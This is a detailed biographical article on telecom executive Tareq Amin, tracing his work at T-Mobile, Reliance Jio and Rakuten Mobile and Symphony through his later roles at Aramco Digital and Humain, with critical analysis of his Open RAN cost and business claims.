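# Tareq Amin: His Career from T-Mobile and Reliance Jio to Rakuten, Aramco Digital and Humain

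## Who is Tareq Amin, and what did he learn at T-Mobile and Reliance Jio?

Tareq Amin is a Jordanian-American telecommunications engineer who has been chief executive of Humain, a Saudi artificial intelligence company, since May 2025. He became known in the mobile industry for helping to build two new national networks, Reliance Jio in India and Rakuten Mobile in Japan. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), founded Humain and now holds 51% of it, and the oil company Saudi Aramco holds the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

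The dates below come from Stackforce's *Tareq Amin*, a recruiting site's copy of what appears to be his own career profile. Humantic AI's *Tareq Amin* has the same dates from 2018 on, but it was probably based on the same profile, so the match is weak confirmation. Both list his Humain job as starting in December 2024, five months before the company's public launch. The last row instead uses the official appointment date, from a Milken Institute speaker biography.

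| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 1999–Jan 2002 | Green Drake Engineering, then Telecom Technology Services | Director of Engineering at both |
| Jan 2002–Feb 2008 | T-Mobile (US) | Director of radio access engineering; from March 2007, head of planning and performance |
| Feb 2008–Feb 2011 | Huawei | Vice President, carrier solutions |
| Feb 2011–Apr 2013 | T-Force | Senior Vice President, Products and Services |
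| Apr 2013–Jun 2018 | Reliance Jio | Senior Vice President, Technology Development and Automation |
| Jun 2018–Aug 2023 | Rakuten Mobile | Chief Technology Officer; from April 2022, Chief Executive |
| Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | Rakuten Symphony | Chief Executive |
| Oct 2023–Dec 2024 | Aramco Digital | Chief Executive |
| Since May 2025 | Humain | Chief Executive |

### What a mobile operator builds

A mobile operator needs the right to use certain radio frequencies. It also needs thousands of sites on towers and rooftops, where antennas and radios exchange signals with nearby phones and a base station turns those signals into data. Cables or microwave links carry the data to the operator's central systems, known as the core, which identify the customer, route calls and internet traffic, and record usage for billing. The antennas, radios and base stations form the radio access network (RAN), which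 links phones to the core. The RAN is the expensive part because it has to be built wherever customers go. Operators also need software, called operations support systems (OSS), to plan, monitor and repair all this equipment.

A greenfield operator builds its network from nothing, with no older equipment or existing customers to accommodate. It can choose a single generation of technology and design its working methods around it, but it must pay for a large part of the network before the first customer pays anything. Jio and Rakuten Mobile were greenfield operators. T-Mobile was an established, or brownfield, operator and had to fit each new technology into a network already carrying traffic.

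### Degree and early posts

Amin told the All-In podcast that he was born in Amman and came to the United States to finish his studies, according to the transcript in Speak AI's *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI Ambition*. He holds a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and physics from Portland State University in Oregon, according to the International Institute of Communications' biography, *Tareq Amin*. The career profile dates his studies to 1990–1996.

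AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) adds that he began his career at Intel. The magazine gives no date or source, and neither the career profile nor the usual conference biographies mention the company. The job is possible, since the profile leaves the years between 1996 and October 1999 empty and Intel is a large employer around Portland, but no second source confirms it.

According to the profile, Amin started in the field, leading engineers who tuned Sprint's network around Portland. He then ran a team of consultants in New York who worked on the network of VoiceStream, the operator that became T-Mobile USA, and moved to T-Mobile in 2002. He spent five years there on radio planning, which included testing new features and managing radio equipment suppliers. In 2007 he took over a department of 80 people responsible for capacity planning, network performance and software tools for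 engineers. Capacity planning means forecasting where traffic will outgrow the existing sites and deciding where to spend first. IIC similarly reports that he managed the budget for capacity, performance and software across T-Mobile's US markets.

Amin has spoken far less about T-Mobile than about Jio, so some of what he learned at T-Mobile has to be inferred. The job would have shown him how a national operator spends its money, and he was in charge of engineering software there several years before he made such software central to his work in India. He later remarked that no operator outside India had ever asked him who made the chips inside a product. In other words, the large Western operators he dealt with bought finished equipment at the supplier's price and did not look closely at its components.

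He then went to work for a supplier, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Accounts differ on how broad his job was. IIC credits him with leading "the company's strategy for all major technologies", while the career profile describes a department serving operators in the United States and Canada, with a team of specialists in core networks, radio access and the links between them. The regional version is more believable because it is more modest and because Zonebourse's *Tareq Amin*, an investor-data page, lists his employer as Huawei's US subsidiary.

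His exact titles in these years come from biographies that employers and event organizers published for his talks. Rakuten's *Tareq Amin*, from one of its own conferences, lists him as Senior Director of National Planning and Performance at T-Mobile and Vice President of Carrier Solutions at Huawei. Later biographies repeat these titles almost word for word. The career profile lists his T-Mobile title as just "Director". It also includes two years at T-Force, a consulting firm in Irvine, California, that the event biographies leave out.

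Such biographies can be badly wrong. One Giant Leap's *Tareq Amin*, a biography for a session at the Saudi technology conference LEAP on August 31, 2026, dates his executive post in India to 2019, when he was already in Japan, and describes him as a former group technology chief of Bharti Airtel, Jio's rival. A second biography hosted by One Giant Leap gives the usual account, with Huawei and T-Mobile. The end of his time in India is better documented. Zonebourse dates it to June 1, 2018, and Rakuten says he joined the company that year.

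### What Jio set out to do

Reliance Industries, the conglomerate chaired by the billionaire Mukesh Ambani, created Jio to sell mobile internet access across India. *Jio Success story of turning India's Internet dreams into reality*, a set of slides by Joshi, a Jio senior vice president, gives the aim as data-based service at affordable prices. Jio's main technical decision was to build only a 4G network, using the LTE standard. Other operators ran LTE alongside their older 2G and 3G equipment, and commonly sent voice calls over the older networks. Jio had no older network, so it had to carry calls as data too, a technique called voice over LTE, but it had only one kind of radio network to buy, install and maintain.

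Amin gave his fullest account of those years in *The risky new way of building mobile broadband networks* (Patel, 2022), an August 2022 interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder. He was in Newport Beach, next to Irvine, when a friend called about the job, and he flew to Dallas to meet three of Jio's leaders, including Ambani. He said India then ranked 154th in the world for mobile broadband penetration, and when he landed in Mumbai his phone showed a 2G symbol that he had not seen in the United States for a decade. He was most struck by the income per customer, which he put at one to two dollars. An operator earning that little per customer cannot pay American prices for its network. Joshi's slides give a comparable income per customer for India in 2023, 141 rupees or about $1.70.

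Jio opened its network to employees and partners on December 27, 2015, and to the public on September 5, 2016, according to an old copy of Wikipedia's article at iiab.live. Reliance Industries says Jio passed 100 million subscribers in under six months. Those subscribers were mostly not paying, because Jio gave the service away for roughly its first six months, as Patel pointed out to Amin. Figures from well after the free period are better evidence of demand. In February 2019, Jio had a little under 300 million subscribers and about 25% of the wireless market, third behind Vodafone Idea and Bharti Airtel, according to regulator's figures reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *Mukesh Ambani of Reliance Jio wants to connect next billion in India*.

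Joshi's slides show that the price of a gigabyte of data across India fell about 95.5% between 2016 and 2023, from 225 rupees to 10.11, while broadband subscriptions rose from 236 million to 868 million. Jio's entry surely explains much of this, but the slides come from a Jio executive and do not separate the company's effect from that of cheaper phones and equipment, or of the price cuts its rivals made to keep their customers.

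### What Amin ran, and what others did

Amin's organization at Jio covered software development, systems engineering, new access networks, technical operations, and research and development, according to IIC. The same biography says that he "drove end-to-end network design and deployment", a much broader claim that includes work other people also led. World Economic Forum's *Manish Mangal* lists Mangal as another Jio senior vice president, with the title Network Development and Engineering. M360 Series' *Mathew Oommen* credits Oommen, a Reliance president who has been with Jio since its inception, with leading its growth from a greenfield project into India's leading provider of 5G, fiber and digital services. Reliance Industries credits the first 100 million subscribers to the leadership of Akash Ambani, a board member since 2014. Corporate biographies tend to give their subjects too much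 credit for a company's work, and Amin's warrants the same caution as the others.

Jio was made possible by its owners, who chose to enter the market, set the prices, and could afford to give the service away while it grew. Reliance Industries' *Digital Services* puts the investment in Jio since its inception at more than $50 billion, a total that includes spending long after Amin left. Suppliers did much of the engineering. Samsung provided the 4G radio equipment, and Cisco equipment for the data network behind it.

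When asked how Jio could be so cheap, Amin credited favorable terms from its partners, the choice to use only LTE, and an efficient process for building sites. He also said that Jio had changed his mind about purchasing. Companies normally invite bids and make suppliers undercut one another, but Jio's leaders preferred to find suppliers whose chief executives cared personally about the project and would treat it as a partnership. A smaller operator could not easily copy this method, because it depends on having someone like Ambani to approach suppliers and on promising them enormous volume.

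### The system for field crews

Amin's team had its clearest role in site construction. He told Patel that Jio had more than 100,000 people working in the field each day. Each of them needed a task, someone had to check the quality of the installation, and someone had to audit the finished site before Jio switched it on. His team built software to manage this sequence, and Jio's employees, contractors and regional organizations all used it. He said up to 400,000 people used it at any one time, which must include many people besides the tower crews.

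Even with low wages, a network can be expensive to build if crews have to return to fix bad installations or if finished sites sit idle until somebody inspects them. With several hundred thousand people involved, small delays add up to a lot of money. A shared record of tasks and inspections is meant to reduce these delays. Managers can also use it to see which sites are ready and which are stuck, without waiting for reports to come up through layers of contractors.

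Amin said the system "changed everything" about how Jio pursued cost efficiency, but he gave no figure for the savings. The number of users measures the size of the operation more than the quality of the software. Better evidence would be a comparison from before and after Jio introduced it, such as the cost of a site or the share of sites needing a second visit. The story does show where his interest in automation came from, and that origin is more practical than his later talk of networks that repair themselves might suggest.

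### The $35 access point

Amin learned his other lesson when he presented Jio's leaders with a plan for small cells, compact base stations that an operator installs in large numbers to add capacity between the big sites. He thought the presentation had gone very well until someone asked him who supplied the chips. He did not know, and was told that to know what a product should cost, he had to know what its components cost.

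Amin took Wi-Fi access points as his test case. A US shop sold one for about $100, while a large supplier charged $1,000 for a model for businesses. He hired five recent graduates, had them open both devices and write down the part numbers, and became convinced that Jio could make its own for less than $100. A year later, he said, Jio had one at a total cost of $35.

That is 96.5% less than the $1,000 purchase price. The comparison overstates the saving, because $35 was only the cost of building the product, while a selling price also has to cover design, software, testing, distribution, warranty repairs, technical support and the seller's profit. An operator that makes its own equipment doesn't pay the seller's profit, but it takes on most of the other costs. Amin called $35 the total cost without listing what it included.

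The cost of each access point then depends heavily on volume. Suppose, for illustration, that design, testing and software cost Jio $5 million on top of the $35 per access point. Spread over 100,000 access points, that adds $50 to each one, for a total of $85. Spread over two million, it adds only $2.50. Unlike most operators, Jio was large enough to hope for the lower figure.

The $1,000 figure is also a questionable comparison, because it was the price of a model made for businesses. Such models typically serve more users at once and come with tools for managing many units together, and Amin did not say whether Jio's version matched that. Jio may not have had to pay that much either, since a buyer of its size can expect a large discount. The $100 model sold in shops is a fairer comparison and reduces the saving to 65%, though this still compares the cost of building a device with a selling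 price. The exercise was useful whatever the exact saving, because a buyer who knows what the parts cost can tell how much of a quotation is margin, and can bargain accordingly or threaten to build the device itself. A friend at the chipmaker Qualcomm told Amin that he was "becoming too dangerous".

### What he could not change

Base stations are a much bigger part of a mobile network than Wi-Fi access points, but Amin made no comparable change to them at Jio. Radio access takes 70 to 80% of an operator's spending in any country, he told Patel, and operators had to buy it from a handful of companies, chiefly Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE. He wanted to separate the software in a base station from the hardware and run it on ordinary servers. He said this was one of two things he could not do in India, and blamed the timing rather than any person.

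The other was to replace the many separate tools operators use to manage their networks with a single platform. His accounts of whether he did this at Jio don't quite agree. The career profile says that he "conceptualized, developed, and launched" a new generation of OSS there, with machine learning built in. In the interview he described the single platform as an idea that he "couldn't drive in Jio". Perhaps the profile refers to the field system and related tools, which he says his team built, and the interview to the complete replacement he had in mind. Either way, he left India in 2018 with both ideas largely untried, and Rakuten's founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, offered him a second greenfield network to try them on.

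## What did he build at Rakuten Mobile, and why did it make him the face of Open RAN?

Amin met Mikitani in 2018 at Mobile World Congress, the mobile industry's annual trade fair in Barcelona. He told Patel that they met by chance and that he knew Rakuten only as a sponsor of the football club FC Barcelona. Rakuten is a Japanese internet company whose loyalty program covers more than 70 of its services, including an online marketplace, a bank and a travel agency. Mikitani wanted to add a mobile network, which would be Japan's fourth, after those of NTT Docomo, KDDI and SoftBank.

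Rakuten CEO Mikitani first considered a conventional network. According to RCR Wireless News' *Ahead of Japan launch, Rakuten CEO teases global ambitions* (2020), he said he had thought of buying equipment from Huawei and beating his competitors on price, until Amin arrived with a different idea. Mikitani might have ruled out Huawei anyway, since Asia Power Watch quotes him as saying that he "cannot take 1% risk" on Huawei or ZTE.

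Amin said in Fierce Network's *Interview with Rakuten's Tareq Amin* (2021) that on his first day he canceled a tender that Rakuten was about to award to traditional suppliers. His first proposal was more cautious: a network that would be half conventional and half Open RAN. An Open RAN is a radio access network whose parts connect through published interfaces, so an operator can buy them from different suppliers. The conventional half would protect Rakuten if the new technology failed, according to Rakuten Symphony's *Rakuten Executives at MWC Barcelona* (2023). He and Mikitani then agreed to use Open RAN everywhere.

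### How the network worked

A conventional base station has two main sets of electronics. The radio head, near the antenna, sends and receives signals. The baseband unit, in a cabinet that Amin likens to a big refrigerator, does the computing that turns those signals into data and divides capacity among nearby phones. Operators normally buy both from one supplier, which designs its own baseband chips and doesn't let other companies' software control its radios.

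Amin began by separating the radios from their software. For the 4G network he bought radio heads from Nokia and baseband software from Altiostar, a small American company that Rakuten invested in and later bought. Nokia had to open its radio heads to another company's software, a decision that he said went up to its board. In SDxCentral's *How Rakuten Mobile corralled vendors for its open RAN vision*, he said he won Nokia over by offering to hire it to manage and build the first phase of the network if it opened the interface. An operator with less work to offer would have had less bargaining power. For the next phase Amin turned from Nokia to the manufacturers Flex and KMW for a combined antenna and radio, according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia not part of second phase Rakuten rollout*, and he chose the Japanese company NEC and the American company Airspan for 5G.

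Rakuten next replaced the baseband cabinet with Altiostar's software, which ran on ordinary Quanta servers with Intel processors. Cisco supplied the cloud software that managed the servers. Altiostar planned about 4,000 locations for the most time-critical processing, plus two central data centers, its head of strategy said in The Mobile Network's *Altiostar gets big RAN win in Rakuten’s virtual network showcase*. Fiber-optic cables linked these sites to the radios. Each tower or rooftop then needed little more than an antenna, a radio head and a power supply, but this relied on Japan's unusually good supply of fiber.

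Automation came last, and it relied on standardized hardware. Amin allowed only six types of server in the whole network and told suppliers that software unable to run on one of them had no place in it, according to SDxCentral's *How Rakuten Mobile overcame first-of-its-kind network challenges*. Once a crew had connected the radio, Rakuten's own software could start and configure a new base station. He said this took less than nine minutes, compared with one to three days for engineers working on site. The system would also add capacity automatically, starting another copy of a function when its use reached 70%, he told McElligott (2019) in *Behind Rakuten’s potential upending of network engineering and operations*.

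### Open, virtualized and cloud-native

"Open", "virtualized" and "cloud-native" describe different features of Rakuten's network, though people often use them interchangeably. "Open" concerns who can supply the parts. "Virtualized" means the network's functions run as software on general-purpose servers. "Cloud-native" means programmers build that software as many small components that can be deployed, scaled and repaired automatically. A supplier could sell virtualized baseband software that works only with its own radios, which is why GSMA Intelligence's *Opening the cloud network* (2020) warns against confusing openness with virtualization.

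Rakuten's network was virtualized from the start, but it was less completely open. It mixed suppliers, but by the time of the 5G launch it had used none of the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes common interfaces for Open RAN, according to The Mobile Network's *Getting the latest on Rakuten’s 5G rollout*. Amin replied that the specifications were not ready, that he had no time to wait for the debates to finish, and that Rakuten had separated hardware from software as the Alliance intended. This is a fair answer for Rakuten, which got the mix of suppliers it wanted. Its approach did less for other operators, because an interface that Nokia opened for one customer does not let any supplier's radio work with any other supplier's software.

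Rakuten Mobile (2020) was partly premature in describing its existing 4G network as cloud-native when it announced its 5G service. The 4G radio software had launched on virtual machines, each of which imitates a complete computer. Amin planned to replace them over the following 18 months with containers, which are much smaller, share one operating system and are quicker to update. He told SDxCentral that virtualization doesn't bring the same benefits as cloud-native design, and that moving to containers means fundamentally reworking the code. The 5G network fit the description better, since everything except its core ran on a container-based platform.

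### The launch and Amin's figures

Rakuten had planned to launch in October 2019, but its full commercial 4G service began on April 8, 2020. 5G followed on September 30 in parts of Tokyo and five other prefectures. The only 4G plan cost 2,980 yen (about $28) a month for unlimited data on Rakuten's own network, which initially covered Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka. Customers elsewhere roamed on KDDI's network.

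In August 2022 Amin told Patel that the network had 279,000 radiating elements, fewer than 250 operations staff, and coverage of 98% of Japan's population. All three figures are his own, and he was inconsistent, also giving 290,000 elements and 96% coverage in the same interview. Radiating elements also far outnumber base stations, since one site has several. Rakuten had a little over 30,000 4G base stations in November 2021, according to Light Reading's *Spectrum-starved Rakuten will be loss-making until 2026*.

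The staff figure is the most striking, and it held up better than some of his forecasts. In 2019 he expected to need no more than 100 operations staff for 40,000 base stations. By March 2020 he had 175 and said the team would never exceed about 350. But the figure excludes much of the labor. He told Patel that the group's largest software center, in India, had more than 3,500 people, though they also developed products for other operators. An unnamed telecom executive told Light Reading that a network that needs fewer technicians may need more programmers, and called the case for automation unproven.

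### Was it really 40% cheaper?

Amin gave different figures for the saving. In February 2020 he said the design cut the cost of building a network by 40% and the cost of running it by 30%. According to RCR Wireless News' *Open RAN Forum* (2020), he said that October that it cut the total cost of ownership, which combines the two, by 30 to 40%. He told Patel that his network was 40% cheaper to run than any competitor's in Japan. The February figures match Rakuten's own breakdown, so the 40% properly refers to the cost of building.

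If a conventional network costs 100 to build, Amin estimated that about 70 goes on radio and 30 on everything else. The 40% saving he claimed would cut 40 from the total. In November 2020 he attributed 60% of the saving, or 24, to radio, according to Fierce Network's *Analysts confirm Rakuten Mobile’s network saves 40% capex on per site basis*. Radio costs would then fall by about 34% and all other costs by about 53%. If the whole saving came from radio, radio costs would have to fall by about 57%.

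Rakuten's breakdown, which Light Reading published, divides the costs differently. It sets a traditional network's construction and running costs at 100 each.

| Cost | Traditional | Rakuten |
|---|---|---|
| **Building the network** | **100** | **60** |
| Software | 30 | 30 |
| Hardware | 45 | 17.5 |
| Deployment | 25 | 12.5 |
| **Running the network** | **100** | **70** |
| Rent and electricity | 40 | 30 |
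| Field maintenance | 35 | 10 |
| Operations center | 10 | 5 |
| Transmission | 10 | 15 |
| Data centers | 5 | 10 |

(The published table has 5 for traditional transmission, but only 10 fits both the total and the 50% increase printed beside it.)

The whole 40% saving in construction comes from putting less equipment at each site and sharing servers among sites, and none of it comes from software. In running costs, cheaper field maintenance accounts for 25 percentage points of the saving and the operations center for only five, so the small operations team that Amin liked to mention contributes little to the total.

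Around the beginning of 2022, the analyst firm New Street Research and a consultancy, BlueNote, provided some outside support when they modeled the network and found savings of about 40% in construction and 30% in running costs for each site. They did not audit Rakuten's bills, and Light Reading complained that the research note didn't explain why the analysts were so convinced. Light Reading also cited an estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro that operators spend $30 billion to $35 billion a year on radio access networks, out of about $150 billion in capital spending. That is 20 to 23%, far below Amin's 70%, though he may also have been counting construction work at the sites. On Dell'Oro's narrower definition, eliminating the cost of radio equipment entirely would still save less than 40%.

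In the same model, however, New Street estimated that Rakuten's cost per gigabyte was 1.5 to 2 times that of its rivals, because Rakuten had far less radio spectrum and was slow to build 5G. If a site costs 60% as much as a rival's but each gigabyte costs 1.5 to 2 times as much, the site must be carrying only 30 to 40% as much traffic. Amin's sites were probably cheaper, then, but his statement to Patel that competitors could hardly match his costs was wrong for cost per gigabyte, the measure that matters most to an operator selling unlimited data.

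Rakuten has kept using the original numbers. Rakuten Symphony's *Analyst white paper tackles truth behind Open RAN success* (2026) repeats the 40% and 30% figures. It adds little independent evidence because Rakuten Symphony, which sells this technology for the group, worked with the analyst on the paper.

### Chips, integration and older networks

Critics said that Open RAN replaced dependence on Ericsson or Nokia with dependence on Intel. Layer 1, the part of the baseband's work that converts radio signals into data and back, requires so much calculation that traditional suppliers design special chips for it. For this work, Rakuten used Intel's general-purpose processors, with extra chips to speed them up, and Intel's FlexRAN software. An executive at Marvell, a rival chipmaker, said that FlexRAN worked only on Intel's processors, while Intel insisted that it could run on AMD's, according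 to Light Reading's *Good luck building a virtual, open RAN*. Scott Petty of Vodafone said some suppliers had claimed to be 30% faster and 30% cheaper, and "it just wasn't true".

Amin conceded part of this. In The Mobile Network's *Rakuten will stick with Intel for vRAN platform*, he called Rakuten's processing unit a big accomplishment but "not my dream", because it needed too many separate chips. He said he had looked at Marvell, Qualcomm and Nvidia but stayed with Intel for its software. He admitted that changing chips would be slow and expensive, but said this was equally true of Ericsson's or Nokia's platforms. That is a reasonable defense of his choice, but it means Open RAN brought less freedom than it was supposed to. He expected Intel's next processors, with the acceleration built in, to solve the problem of separate chips. Rakuten Mobile was still using Intel chips in 2026, according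 to Rakuten Symphony.

Radios were scarce as well. Countries use different frequency bands, and the big suppliers employ tens of thousands of people to make equipment for all of them. Amin told Patel that finding companies to do this for Open RAN was his "number-one challenge", and that he had funded smaller manufacturers himself. In April 2023 he told Hollingworth (2023), in *What is most important when preparing for Open RAN?*, that component prices had not yet reached parity with those of traditional equipment. This seems to conflict with his talk of cheap hardware. It suggests that Rakuten saved money by using fewer parts, and that an operator that could not remove as much equipment would save less.

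Another objection was that somebody has to make all the parts work together. In Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile’s CTO says RAN wasn’t as troublesome as other things*, Neil McRae, chief architect of the British operator BT, explained that when something broke, BT called its supplier, which fixed it. With separate parts, BT would have to call several suppliers and employ programmers to find the fault. BT had found that separating the parts of its core network raised costs.

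Amin acknowledged the extra work, saying Rakuten had to become "the glue" for its suppliers. Rethink Research reports that it hired about 300 engineers for the job. Only 10% of his problems came from radio, and billing and customer activation gave him more trouble than he had expected. To limit the work, he chose one main software supplier each for radio, core and cloud. This made integration easier, but Rakuten mixed software less freely than the word "open" might suggest. Rakuten later bought its suppliers of radio, cloud and operations software, which brought much of the system under one owner again.

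The hardest objection for Amin to answer was that Rakuten had built its network from scratch. Analysys Mason's *All eyes are on Rakuten Mobile’s MNO launch* (2020) argued that only a new entrant could build so lean an operation, and that others could copy it only in part. Amin at first answered that attitude mattered more. He told SDxCentral that his advantage was a "greenfield mentality", meaning a team willing to take risks. Most of his engineers came from outside telecom. But an established operator's customers expect every existing feature to keep working, and by October 2022 Amin had moved closer to his critics' view. "I really was naive," he said of matching those features, according to RCR Wireless News' *Rakuten Symphony CEO—’this close’ on brownfield wins*. One such feature was Cat-M1, a low-power connection for devices such as sensors. Rakuten had never needed it in Japan, so his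 engineers had to develop it for operators elsewhere.

### "No Plan B"

Several large operators were promoting Open RAN in 2020, but Light Reading's *Rakuten Mobile can lay claim to disrupter-of-the-year* (2020) judged that only Rakuten had deployed it commercially on a sizable scale in cities. Amin could therefore describe a working network when others were still discussing trials. He said he had held calls with executives from more than 75 operators by September 2021. Enrique Blanco, Telefónica's technology chief, predicted that half of his company's radio upgrades between 2022 and 2025 would use Open RAN, and cited Rakuten as proof that it worked.

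Amin usually said that he had stuck to his convictions while others ridiculed him. "People thought I was nuts," he said in Cisco's *Rakuten Mobile Builds the World’s First Cloud-native, Software-defined 5G Network* (2021). His rule for such projects was "No Plan B for me", and he told Patel that a fallback might tempt him to look for a way out. The rule may have helped him with suppliers, who could see that Rakuten had no conventional network to fall back on. But it describes his final decision better than his planning, because his first pitch was half conventional.

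The equipment makers Ericsson and Huawei maintained that Open RAN performed worse than their own products, according to Light Reading's *Rakuten thanks Nokia for 4G but says NEC is 'our future'*, while their critics said the two companies feared for their business. Amin dismissed the attacks as "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" and pointed to outside audits of his network's quality, but did not name the auditors in his interviews. The trade press mostly liked him. RCR Wireless News called him "a legend in the telecom world", and Rethink Research later described him as a "high-profile and visionary cheerleader" for Open RAN.

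The Mobile Network was also friendly to Amin, but it checked some of his claims. He said Rakuten and NEC had developed a 5G antenna "from the ground up", although NEC had announced a similar product before Rakuten became involved. He also said nobody had wanted to work with AirHop, one of his software suppliers, but AirHop had worked extensively with Jio. The Mobile Network still thought Rakuten went much further with its suppliers than other operators did. Amin had used his influence with Intel to get NEC cheaper chips for the antenna, then asked NEC to disclose its production costs and accept an agreed margin on top.

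## Did the Rakuten venture succeed, and why did he leave in 2023?

Rakuten Mobile had a working network by the summer of 2021. In August, Rakuten launched Rakuten Symphony, with Amin as chief executive, to sell the technology to other operators. Amin told Fierce Network that while the network was being built, he had suggested to Mikitani that they package it and "offer this platform to the world". Both businesses now depended on his design. Rakuten Mobile had to win customers from three large rivals in Japan, and Symphony had to persuade other operators to buy the technology. The network later served more than 11 million subscriptions, but neither business met the forecasts Amin made for it.

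### What Symphony sold, and to whom

Symphony started with five business units. One sold cloud software for running a network's servers, later including Robin.io's products, and another sold Altiostar's baseband software. A third sold operations support systems, drawing on InnoEye, a software company Rakuten had also bought. The other two offered digital tools for customers and Rakuten's own internet services.

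Rakuten Group recorded a gain of 59.5 billion yen in 2021 when it bought the rest of Altiostar. The gain came from revaluing the shares it already held and brought in no cash.

Some in the industry complained that a company selling all these parts together would lock operators in, just as Ericsson and Nokia had. According to *Can Rakuten Symphony become a $100 billion business?* (Kinney, 2021), Amin replied that he disliked the word "vendor" and wanted Symphony to be a "platform provider". That did not address the complaint, but Symphony's contract with its first big customer, the German company 1&1, gave him a better argument, because Symphony agreed to show 1&1 the full cost of the network, including the price of each component.

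1&1 hired Symphony in August 2021 to build the whole of Germany's fourth mobile network, a fully virtualized network using Open RAN. Amin said he won the contract by logging into Rakuten Mobile's live systems and showing 1&1 how they performed, instead of presenting slides. But 1&1, like Rakuten Mobile, was building its network from scratch, so the sale was not evidence that the design would suit an established operator. The project fell behind because 1&1 struggled to secure towers and sites. Its mobile service started in December 2023, four months after Amin left.

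The two well-known American customers bought much less. Dish, a satellite television company that was building its own Open RAN network, bought a Symphony tool for collecting data on the network's performance. AT&T bought operations software, which Mikitani wrote in *Five years on, Rakuten Symphony's opportunity to change telecom* was helping the company "transform its network operations". An operator can add such software without replacing any radios, so AT&T's purchase is little evidence of whether it wanted a network like Rakuten's. AT&T chose Ericsson for its large radio upgrade in December 2023.

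### Amin's forecasts for Symphony

Amin put Symphony's total addressable market at $130 billion "spent by 2030", which he called "very realistic". That market covers everything operators might spend on such products, whoever sold them. The $100 billion in Kinney's headline was not a sales forecast by Amin. He did not say whether the $130 billion meant spending in a single year or over the whole period.

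Symphony has won very little of the $130 billion on either reading. Its revenue was 85.69 billion yen (about $570 million) in 2025 and 283.86 billion yen from its launch to the end of that year, according to Rakuten Symphony (2026), or roughly 0.4% and 1.5% of the $130 billion. These figures may overstate its success with outside customers, because Symphony did not say how much of the revenue came from other Rakuten companies.

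In October 2022 Amin told journalists that Symphony was "already a unicorn", meaning a private company worth at least $1 billion. He promised to explain the valuation soon and said Symphony would shortly announce deals that proved it, including some with brownfield operators. When he left ten months later, Symphony had announced no major brownfield deal in 2023, according to The Mobile Network's *Tareq Amin out at Rakuten Mobile and Symphony*.

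The valuation had some basis at the time. Rakuten Group reported that Symphony's quarterly revenue jumped from $90 million to $231 million at the end of 2022, and investors often value a growing software company at several times its annual sales. But the growth did not last, and Symphony's revenue averaged about $140 million a quarter in 2025.

### Rakuten Mobile's losses

Amin also predicted in 2022 that Rakuten Mobile would break even in 2023. Rakuten did not mention the target when it published its 2022 results the following February, according to Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile seems to back off its plans for 2023 breakeven*. Analysts at New Street Research noted that Rakuten now expected higher losses in 2023 and had acknowledged for the first time that the parent company might need to raise capital.

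The losses below are for Rakuten's whole mobile segment, which includes Symphony and some smaller businesses. The subscriber numbers are for Rakuten Mobile's own network.

| Year | Operating loss, billion yen | Subscribers at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 227.3 | No comparable figure (over 2 million applications) |
| 2021 | 421.2 | About 4.5 million |
| 2022 | 492.8 | 4.46 million |
| 2023 | 337.5 | 6.09 million |

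The loss figures come from Rakuten's annual results, including Rakuten Group for 2020 and 2021. Rakuten later restated the 2022 loss as 479.3 billion yen (Rakuten Group, *Notice Regarding Differences in Consolidated Financial Results between FY2022 and FY2023*, 2024). The Japan Times (2024) gives the subscriber numbers for 2022 and 2023, and the 2021 number follows from New Street's estimate that Rakuten Mobile lost 15,000 subscribers during 2022. Rakuten's headline figure for 2022 was 5.06 million, but that included customers it served over other operators' networks.

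Over the four years, the segment lost nearly 1.5 trillion yen (roughly $12 billion at the exchange rates of the time). Rakuten was building base stations about five years ahead of its original schedule, paying KDDI for roaming, and giving many customers a free first year, so cheaper base stations could reduce only part of the losses.

The company was far from breaking even. Rakuten Mobile alone lost about 460 billion yen in 2022, according to TelecomTV's *For Rakuten Mobile, scale is still elusive as it enters Phase 3*. That is about 8,600 yen a month for each of its 4.46 million subscribers, while the average subscriber was paying 1,805 yen a month by the end of the year. To break even, the company needed several times as many customers on much the same network, and it could not plausibly have found them in a year.

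Amin's record as chief executive was better than the break-even forecast suggests. He took over on March 30, 2022, as Rakuten Mobile (2022) had announced that February, and within months the company ended its essentially free service for light users. Average revenue per customer more than doubled between the first and last quarters of 2022. The company lost only 15,000 subscribers that year, a respectable result given that everyone had to start paying, and its subscriber base began to grow again in December.

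The forecast was still wrong under any common definition of break-even. Rakuten Mobile's operating loss was 322.5 billion yen in 2023, according to TelecomTV's *Rakuten Group FY2023 and Q4 FY2023 financial results highlights*. The mobile segment lost 179.1 billion yen even before depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads equipment costs over the equipment's useful life.

### The departure

Amin left Rakuten on August 7, 2023, with immediate effect. He had been co-CEO of Rakuten Mobile (Rakuten Mobile, 2023), a post he shared with Kazuhiro Suzuki. He also stepped down as chief executive of Symphony and vice president of the parent group. Mikitani took over as Symphony's chief executive. Sharad Sriwastawa, Rakuten Mobile's technology chief, became Symphony's acting president and joined Suzuki as co-CEO of Rakuten Mobile.

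The Mobile Network pointed out that the first announcement gave no reason and did not thank him. Rakuten then told reporters that he had decided to leave "due to personal reasons" and credited him with helping to establish the network, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin has left Rakuten* (2023).

Amin's own statement on LinkedIn is consistent with this. He wrote that he had decided to step down after "considerable reflection and deliberation" and wanted to devote his energy to his children. He also thanked Rakuten's leaders for their "unwavering support" and said he looked forward to new challenges. *楽天モバイル退任のタレック・アミン氏がコメント「簡単な決断ではなかったが、正しいと信じている」* (金子, 2023) contains the full text. Amin started at Aramco Digital that October.

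Analysts regretted his departure but did little to explain it. Fierce Network's *Tareq Amin departs from Rakuten* quoted Leonard Lee of Next Curve, who called him "the poster child for open RAN" and his exit "a sore loss for the movement". It also quoted a harsher comment on Rakuten by Chris Hoare of New Street, who had written after the company's first-quarter 2023 results that building a mobile business takes capital and time, and that "Rakuten is increasingly out of both."

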